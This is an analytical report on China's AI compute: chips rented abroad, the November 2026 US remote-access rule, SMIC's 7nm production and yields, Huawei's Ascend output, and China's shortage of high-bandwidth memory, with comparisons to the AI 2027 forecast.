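ChinaTalk used a simulation to reach its median of 1.03 million H100e and range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It gave a range of possible sizes to each cluster that Chinese companies are known to have built or reserved abroad. The most important is ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, followed by projects for Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered rentals.

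King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that a Chinese company could in principle have rented about 9 million H100e. About 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services leaves about 16 million. The leading American AI developers use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million. King reaches 9 million by also excluding some of the chips whose owners Epoch AI could not identify.

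This is a very loose upper limit, because other customers already rent many of those chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate would be 11% of them, and the top of its range would be 20%.

King's lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists have reported. She thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. But any undiscovered rentals would raise the total, so the true figure is more likely to be above 670,000 unless the reports include chips that operators have not yet installed. ChinaTalk used many of the same kinds of report but also allowed for undiscovered rentals, which may explain much of the difference between the two estimates. Because they rely on similar reports, their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

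King calculates that rentals of this size could raise China's compute by over 60%. That holds only if China starts with about 1.1 million H100e, which is roughly its legal imports plus Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e inside China, including smuggled chips. Relative to that total, renting 670,000 H100e would add 37%, and ChinaTalk's median estimate of rentals would add 56%.

### The known sites

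Few of the sites have published chip counts. The table converts four of these counts at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip. For Megaspeed, it instead uses about 2.2 H100e per chip, on the assumption that its mix of chips is the same as that of the chips missing from its sites.

| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |
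| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 38,000 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 6,000 |
| Various Chinese companies | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | 86,000 mixed | Up to 190,000 |

The ByteDance deal shows how quickly a rental can grow. According to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the build-out is worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of all the hardware Aolani had before. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal dates from December 2025.

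The table's figure of 86,000 Megaspeed chips covers those that Nvidia located at Megaspeed's sites and excludes the roughly 50,000 that are missing. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it is unclear how much of its fleet they use. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation.

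The four rows total at most about 324,000 H100e, less than a third of ChinaTalk's median and about half of King's lower limit. The Johor cluster probably accounts for a good part of the remainder, but ChinaTalk could give only a range for it, not a chip count.

Another weakness is that ChinaTalk compares its rental total with the world's stock at the end of 2025, although many of these deals are recent and some of the chips were probably not running by then. If a third of the rented chips arrived in early 2026, China's share of world compute, including rented chips, would have been about 12% at the end of 2025, not 14%.

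### What rented chips are good for

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs, because of latency, the delay as data travels between China and the data centre. This seems wrong. The chips in a training run have to exchange data very quickly, but they sit in the same building. An engineer in Beijing only needs to send the code and the training data and check on progress. Latency would matter if a company split one run between Malaysia and China.

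Chinese companies' behaviour also suggests that distance is not a major obstacle. The House Select Committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. It says Chinese companies generally train their most advanced models abroad and use domestic chips for less demanding inference.

A reader who disputed ChinaTalk's claim about latency thought Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably the bigger barrier. Those restrictions would matter most when a company wants to train on its customers' conversations or answer users in China from a foreign data centre. They would affect training on public text much less. This fits the division of labour the committee describes, and it means companies can't freely swap rented chips for domestic ones.

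Whether a rented cluster is large enough to train a new model depends on the model. Tan reports the argument that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. In about 20 days, however, that cluster, at about 5,750 H100e, could supply the computing time that DeepSeek reported for training V3. V3 dates from late 2024, and the figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, but a cluster of this size is still useful for far more than small adjustments.

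### The November 2026 rule

The new rule sets the licence threshold for each data centre abroad at a total of 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. ByteDance's Malaysian deal is over a hundred times that threshold.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's workload across several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share workloads. Renting out a million H100e without licences would take well over a thousand separate data centres, each serving Chinese customers up to the limit. A smaller developer could still get some use out of the compute allowed. V3's final training run would take about five months on 750 H100s.

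The rule exempts American cloud companies from its separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, but WilmerHale finds no such exemption from the limit on renting. Oracle would therefore need a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Johor above the threshold. The rule makes an exception for data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing power only for recommending products or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. This could protect some of ByteDance's rentals, but not those it uses to train or run chatbots.

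The effect on chips already installed is less clear. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), existing providers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. An operator might keep its Chinese customers and give up buying more American chips. But most providers want the next generation of chips, so many of them should comply.

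BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's compute. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that renting was outside its rules.

BIS's legal authority is uncertain too. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control remote access in the same way as exports, and this suggests that it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but as of mid-November it had not become law. The bill would not ban anything by itself, because BIS would still have to write the restrictions.

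The bill would matter most for data centres inside the United States. Tan explains that supplying chips to an American data centre is not an export, so BIS has little power over who rents them. The November rule appears to leave Chinese companies able to rent chips there. Tan expected that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards American ones, where the US government could watch them more closely and cut them off more easily.

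### Could Washington cut off access in a crisis?

Washington can stop new supply fairly reliably, because Nvidia and the server makers have to check where their chips are going. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Stopping supply would hurt China quickly even if every existing rental continued, because the world's stock of compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a fixed quantity of rented chips loses 60% of its share in a year.

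Existing rentals would be harder to end completely. Chinese customers could rent through shell companies or split their work among many providers, and Tan notes that BIS already struggles to check what happens to exported hardware. Diplomacy may be the bigger obstacle. When Washington extended its controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that after the November rule China's commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Washington could therefore suspend the rule or grant licences freely.

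If all the rentals ChinaTalk counts ended, the compute available to Chinese companies would drop from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million H100e, or from 14% of the world's stock to 9%. The world total would not change, because other customers would rent the chips.

### Rented chips and AI 2027

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* allows for rentals by crediting China with half of the compute owned by the "rest of the world". This category excludes American companies, which own most of the world's rentable chips. If Oracle owns the Johor cluster, which may be the largest single rental, Dean's method would count it in the American share even while ByteDance used all of it. The method works better for Aolani's and Megaspeed's chips. Dean's estimate of China's total was still close to ChinaTalk's.

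Chips rented abroad are also hard to reconcile with the scenario's national project. By August 2027, the zone at Tianwan holds 60% of Chinese compute, and it can hold only chips that are inside China. Dean separately expects Chinese AGI development to use about 12% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. China's four largest technology companies own 8% in his forecast, so the other 4 percentage points, or 4 million H100e, would have to come from smuggled chips and foreign data centres.

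A Chinese national project could use foreign data centres for separate experiments, or move commercial work there to free up chips at home. But it could not ship rented chips to Tianwan, and it would have to trust foreign operators with its most valuable models. Using foreign data centres this way would also give Washington a strong reason to enforce the November rule strictly. Of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count, 36% are rented, so even if the government seized every chip in the country, it could bring together less than two-thirds of the compute Chinese companies now use.

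## How many AI chips can Huawei and SMIC make?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 it made about 800,000, many of them with processor dies from TSMC. Huawei has probably used up most of those dies, so it now depends on SMIC for nearly all of its processors. SMIC can probably make enough dies for well over 1.5 million chips a year. The main limit on Huawei's production is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

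### How SMIC prints a 7-nanometre chip

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The closest spacing they can print in one pass, measured from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, is:

spacing = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. With k at 0.28, they can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one pass, but the closest wires on a 7nm-class chip are about 40 nanometres apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print those wires in one pass.

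Without EUV, SMIC has to print the layer in several passes, a method called multipatterning. In the simplest version, it prints and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. Another version prints guide lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each one, and removes the guides, leaving two narrower lines per guide. Repeating the process gives four.

Every pass needs its own coating, etching and cleaning. A DUV machine that exposes a layer three times can process only a third as many wafers for that layer, so SMIC needs more machines for the same output. The passes also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and each one can ruin more dies. If 20 extra steps each spoiled 1% of the dies, 18% would be lost.

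SMIC can still make 7nm-class chips with machines it has. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study, that ASML's older NXT:1980 machines are good enough for this and that ASML could still sell the machines to some SMIC factories.

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI puts it between the 5nm and 7nm generations. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips is about twice as dense. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser than N+3, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5nm before the end of the decade.

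### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield, or fraction of dies that work, is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The yield would be about 18% for the Ascend 910C's dies, which are about 665 mm² each, and 35% for the newer Ascend 950's dies, which are about 400 mm².

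A standard 300-millimetre wafer also fits more of the 950's smaller dies, about 143 compared with 80 of the 910C's. At these yields, SMIC would get 50 working dies per wafer for the 950 and 14 for the 910C. Each chip uses two dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise suggests that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields.

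SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a September 2026 estimate from the Center for a New American Security of 26% for SMIC's 7nm process, compared with 90% at TSMC. He doesn't say which die size the estimate applies to, and a yield figure means little without that. The usable fraction may also be higher than the formula gives, because a designer can switch off a die's faulty sections and sell the rest as a slower chip.

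### How many advanced wafers does SMIC make?

Estimates of China's advanced wafer supply differ by more than a factor of two. The lowest is fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, a Nikkei figure cited in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* also cites figures from the bank UBS, but these cover a much wider range of processes.

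| Source | What it covers | 2025 or early 2026 | End of 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | China's output, 7nm class and better | Under 20,000 | – | 100,000 (target for 2027 or early 2028) |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity, 7nm and better | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| UBS | China's capacity, 28nm and better | 30,000 to 50,000 | – | 150,000 to 160,000 |

The UBS range includes the 28nm and 22nm lines, which suggests that the lower 7nm figure is closer to actual production. Machines that SMIC owns but cannot yet use may explain some of the gap, because an estimate based on equipment purchases would count them. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not have the supporting tools, so the machines might not form working production lines in 2026.

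The targets are even less certain. Nikkei also reported a plan for a further 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. According to TrendForce, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026 and that China aimed to triple its output of AI processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will rise about 1.9-fold in chips and 1.7-fold in H100 equivalents, well short of tripling.

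SMIC's own results provide little information about 7nm, because most of its business is in older processes. It used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, and James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that it raised prices. But the AI-related demand that Zhao mentioned was for power, memory and controller chips, which are mostly made on older lines. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC may buy more equipment for those lines. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that could last until mid or late 2028.

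### From wafers to finished chips

The number of chips Huawei can make in a year is:

chips = wafers a month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

Suppose SMIC gives Huawei's AI chips 10,000 wafers a month, about half of Nikkei's figure for China. That is 120,000 wafers a year, which hold 9.6 million dies of the 910C's size. At a 26% yield, 2.5 million of them work, enough for 1.25 million chips with two dies each. If 80% survive packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumes, Huawei finishes about 1 million 910Cs a year, or 800,000 H100e.

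The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges are rough, since neither company publishes any of these numbers.

| Input | Range | 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for Ascend dies | 5,000 to 20,000 | 0.5 million to 2.0 million |
| Die yield | 18% to 50% | 0.7 million to 1.9 million |
| Packaging yield | 70% to 95% | 0.9 million to 1.2 million |

The wafer supply matters most, because both SMIC's total and Huawei's part of it are unknown. Die yield comes a close second.

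Huawei's choice of design can matter as much as either. With the same density of defects, the 950's smaller dies would have a yield of about 44%, and the same 10,000 wafers would give 3 million 950s. Each has only about half the computing power of an H100, but together they would provide 1.5 million H100e, nearly twice as much as the 910Cs.

By the same arithmetic, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 need fewer than 8,000 wafers a month, even if SMIC makes every die. Patel and colleagues similarly conclude that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. They write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but this should be millions a year, because that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, and most would have defects.

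### The dies from TSMC

Until at least 2025, Huawei didn't depend on SMIC's yields because it had Ascend dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained just over 2.9 million of them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. If that $500 million paid for all the dies, each cost about $170.

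Patel and colleagues count 507,000 finished Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These chips contain about 2 million dies. If a fifth of dies are lost in packaging, Huawei needed about 2.5 million, so TSMC's dies could have covered both years and left up to 400,000 for 2026.

SMIC was also making Ascend dies in those years, so more dies could be left. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2.5 million in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. Together with TSMC's dies, that would be more than twice as many as Huawei used. But they also write that all the processors available in 2025 would have been enough for only 1.175 million Ascends, which is hard to reconcile with their forecast for SMIC.

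In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts during 2026. There is no public count of what Huawei still has. If a shortage of memory has limited assembly, some TSMC dies may still be unused. Either way, they can't contribute much after 2026, since even 400,000 dies would make only about 160,000 910Cs.

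### How many Ascends has Huawei made?

Published figures for 2025 differ by a factor of four. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues reject a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. Huawei's target was reportedly 400,000, according to an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million in 2026.

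The lowest estimates for 2026 come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and from Patel and colleagues. According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The table converts these at 2.5 H100e each. It derives most of the die counts, and the H100e figures for sources that give only chip counts, from the mix of chips.

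| Year | Source | Finished chips | Processor dies in them | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | Over 500,000 | At least 170,000 |
| 2024 | You and colleagues | – | – | 180,000 |
| 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 | At most 400,000 | At most 150,000 |
| 2025 | Huawei's reported target | 400,000 | 400,000 to 800,000 | 130,000 to 310,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 1.5 million | 550,000 |
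| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | – | 530,000 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, domestic HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | 500,000 to 600,000 | 190,000 to 230,000 |
| 2026 | Institute for Progress | – | – | 155,000 to 400,000 |
| 2026 | Huawei's reported plan | 1.5 million | 3 million | – |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 3 million | 880,000 |

Kessler's figure would be easier to reconcile with the others if he meant chips China could make without TSMC's dies, but it may have been too low. Estimates have tended to rise. In December 2025, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations used 800,000 chips in 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI now both estimate the actual number at 800,000. McGuire's equivalent assumptions for 2026 and 2027 are 2 million and 4 million.

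The two estimates of chip output in 2026 are closer than they seem because they count different chips. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall because they counted only chips with Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects almost the same number of those chips, 240,000, but its estimate also includes 1.26 million chips that use foreign HBM or a slower type of memory.

Epoch AI's 2026 total is still a forecast. It agrees with Huawei's reported plan, but that is weak support because companies miss their plans. Demand shouldn't limit Huawei's output. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has postponed large-scale exports because it can't yet fill domestic orders.

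### Who else needs SMIC's wafers?

Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors had sold almost as many AI chips as Huawei by the count that ChinaTalk published in April 2026, but far less compute:

| Designer | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 0.56 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
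| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Five others | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

Liang and Li (July 2026) describe SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate limit than the ability to design chips (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). This fits the low estimate of SMIC's output much better than the high one.

Phone processors take up a large part of SMIC's capacity. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with its own Kirin processors since August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. If all of them had the 137 mm² die and 70% yield in Epoch AI's example, they would have taken about 8,500 wafers a month. Adding the 8,000 for Ascend dies gives 16,500. That leaves at most 3,500 for everyone else if Nikkei is right that China makes fewer than 20,000, but at least 28,500 if SMIC's capacity is really 45,000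 to 60,000.

Huawei's phone production suggests that it isn't desperate for AI processor dies. At the yields in the worked example, the wafers that go into its phones could make over 2 million more Ascend 950s a year. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could switch those wafers to Ascends, yet it put a new phone processor into mass production in 2026. A company with spare memory and too few dies would be tempted to switch, but phones are profitable, so this is only modest evidence.

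Huawei's competitors are under more pressure, partly because of US rules. Chinese chip designers that still used foreign foundries will probably turn to SMIC, because the November 2026 rule ends the self-certification that ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls a loophole. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned of a growing shortage of computing power and that the company will train more of its Qwen models on T-Head chips.

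Beijing is increasing demand as well. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a proposed network of data centres that would use 80% domestic chips, with a target date of 2028. A wafer that goes to T-Head or Cambricon instead of Huawei still adds to China's total, though perhaps by less, since their chips are slower. The difference depends on their die size.

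### New factories and lithography machines

SMIC was still the only Chinese company making 7nm-class chips in volume in August 2026. Patel and colleagues had cited reports that factories linked to Huawei might together produce more than SMIC during 2026. Huawei spent on that scale, buying $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But two of the companies linked to it, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, were still building pilot lines in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

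Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has reportedly started 7nm production and is expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. At the yields in the worked example, 3,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 900,000 Ascend 950s a year. But a new factory's yields would probably be much lower at first, so Hua Hong can't change the 2026 total. It could matter in 2027.

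Chinese EUV machines almost certainly won't matter by then. The Shenzhen prototype is the only known sign of progress, and Epoch AI expects no usable Chinese machines until after 2030. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has acknowledged that China's chipmakers have to keep using DUV, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

China cannot yet replace ASML's DUV machines either. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the leading Chinese maker, announced one for 28nm chips in 2023, but Heffernan cites a report that no chipmaker has ever used it. In November 2026, Ma reported that SMEE was exhibiting a dry machine, an older and less precise type. SMIC's expansion in 2027 therefore depends on foreign machines it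 already has or can still import.

### Is domestic production growing as AI 2027 expected?

*AI 2027* has Huawei adding 2 million 910Cs between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Adding half of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate to half of its 2026 estimate gives about 1.15 million Ascends of all types, over 40% fewer. The compute totals are much closer, at 800,000 H100e in the scenario and about 705,000 from the same halves of Epoch AI's estimates, because the scenario counts each 910C at half the usual value.

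Dean's forecast that Chinese production would grow through SMIC but stay years behind has also held up, although much of the growth before 2026 came from dies made by TSMC. Chinese production grew more slowly than the rest of the world's. Huawei made about 4% of the world's new compute in 2025 and will make about 3% in 2026 if the world's stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100e.

The gap in efficiency is, if anything, wider than the three years in the scenario. An Ascend 950 has about as much processor silicon as an H100 but half the speed. Dean expected the average new AI chip of 2026 to have 1.64 times the H100's speed per unit of area, or 3.3 times the 950's. At the rate of improvement he expected, the 950 is about four years behind.

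Huawei's next chip won't do much to close the gap. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the first version of the Ascend 960 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Huawei says the 960 will be twice as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both on the same N+3 process. Most of the extra speed will therefore have to come from more silicon in each chip, and a wafer of 960s will provide little more compute than a wafer of 950s.

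Huawei's output can then grow in 2027 only if SMIC supplies more wafers or improves its yields. SMIC has room to do both. With 20,000 wafers a month and the yields in the worked example, it could make dies for about 3 million H100e a year, over three times Huawei's expected output in 2026. But Huawei could finish only as many of those chips as it had memory for.

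## Why does memory limit China's chip output?

Huawei can probably get enough processor dies from SMIC, but it has no comparable source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US rules have kept foreign suppliers from selling HBM separately to China since December 2024. Huawei has probably used up most of the HBM it bought before then, and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, can't yet produce HBM in volume. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 will contain Chinese HBM.

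China's requests in trade talks also suggest that memory is its main shortage. In 2025, it asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues.

### What a processor can do without HBM

To generate each token of an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation so far from memory. If the two take up 80 gigabytes, memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second can supply them 20 times a second, and memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second can supply them 50 times. A faster processor would not change either number. Operators can only partly make up for slow memory by using each reading of the parameters to serve many users.

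HBM is fast because its connection to the processor is very wide. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) counts over 1,000 wires between the processor and one recent type of HBM stack. A circuit board can't hold that many wires so close together, so the stacks have to sit right beside the processor. They fit along only two of its edges, because the other two carry its links to other chips. Manufacturers therefore add capacity by making the stacks taller.

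To cope with the HBM shortage, Huawei designed its Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950DT has up to 144 GB of memory at 4 terabytes per second, while the 950PR has 128 GB at only 1.6. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM.

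Huawei intends the 950PR for "prefill", the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it does much more arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters from memory. Slow memory therefore slows prefill only a little, but it greatly slows the next stage, in which the model writes its answer. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Huawei can therefore sell a processor without HBM, but only for part of the work that an Nvidia chip does.

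Huawei describes the memory in both versions as its own HBM, without naming the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) accordingly lists 112 GB of HBM on a card built around the 950PR. Epoch AI's interpretation fits the quantities better. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which would need 84 to 96 million GB of memory. CXMT could probably make only about 35 million GB of HBM in time for that year's chips (calculated below).

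### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM starts as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with metal to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds the back away until the metal shows, and adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. After testing the dies, it stacks eight or twelve good ones on a base die, which handles communication with the processor. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. The manufacturer then tests the finished stack.

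The vertical connections take up space that could otherwise store data. Patel, Xie and Bennett report that SK Hynix fits 0.16 gigabits into a square millimetre of its HBM3, compared with 0.296 in ordinary memory of the same manufacturing generation. They also give a simple rule for the losses in stacking:

stack yield = (success rate of each bond)^(number of bonds)

One failed bond can ruin the whole stack, including all the good dies in it. Small differences in the success rate therefore have large effects:

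| Success rate of each bond | Eight-layer stacks that work | Twelve-layer stacks that work |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

The rule is somewhat optimistic for tall stacks, because slight unevenness that is harmless in a few layers can add up to a defect over many. Stacks without defects can still be lost during packaging. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, and one packaging failure can waste them all.

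### Huawei's foreign stockpile

Chinese companies obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the US controls and the compliance deadline. Samsung had stacks to sell because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had put about 6.1 million into finished chips, at four stacks per 910B and eight per 910C. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks in all. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

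The smuggling estimate is much weaker than the rest. SemiAnalysis has alleged that HBM reached China attached to non-functional chips, from which buyers could remove it. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed. But *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that Chinese companies still get HBM3 through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries. Epoch AI infers the smuggled volume from unusual increases in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

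The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of which memory goes into Huawei's 2026 chips. The last column follows from its ratings for each chip.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

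Over 40% of Huawei's compute in 2026 depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that will not last into 2027.

Prices suggest the shortage is already severe. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, published in October 2026, says HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive.

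### What CXMT made in 2026

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but HBM is a tiny part of its business. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect HBM to take nearly 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Digital Today cites a reported plan for 60,000 in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with CXMT's slow progress.

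CXMT has good commercial reasons to expand HBM production slowly. The world is short of ordinary memory too, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, at a higher margin. CXMT's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to shift more wafers to HBM anyway, because they think the government will push it to.

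The published yields are low:

- Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass their first test and 70% of eight-layer stacks survive assembly, or about 25% overall.
- The Korean newspaper Chosun reported an initial yield of 25% to 30% for the same product. Only about 70% of those stacks pass the final test, which leaves 18% to 21%, according to the Russian summary *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026).
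- Reuters' sources put the yield of HBM3E, the next generation, at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

The first estimate is a modelling assumption and the other two rely on anonymous sources, but all three suggest CXMT loses at least 70% of what it makes. Reuters' sources also say CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests.

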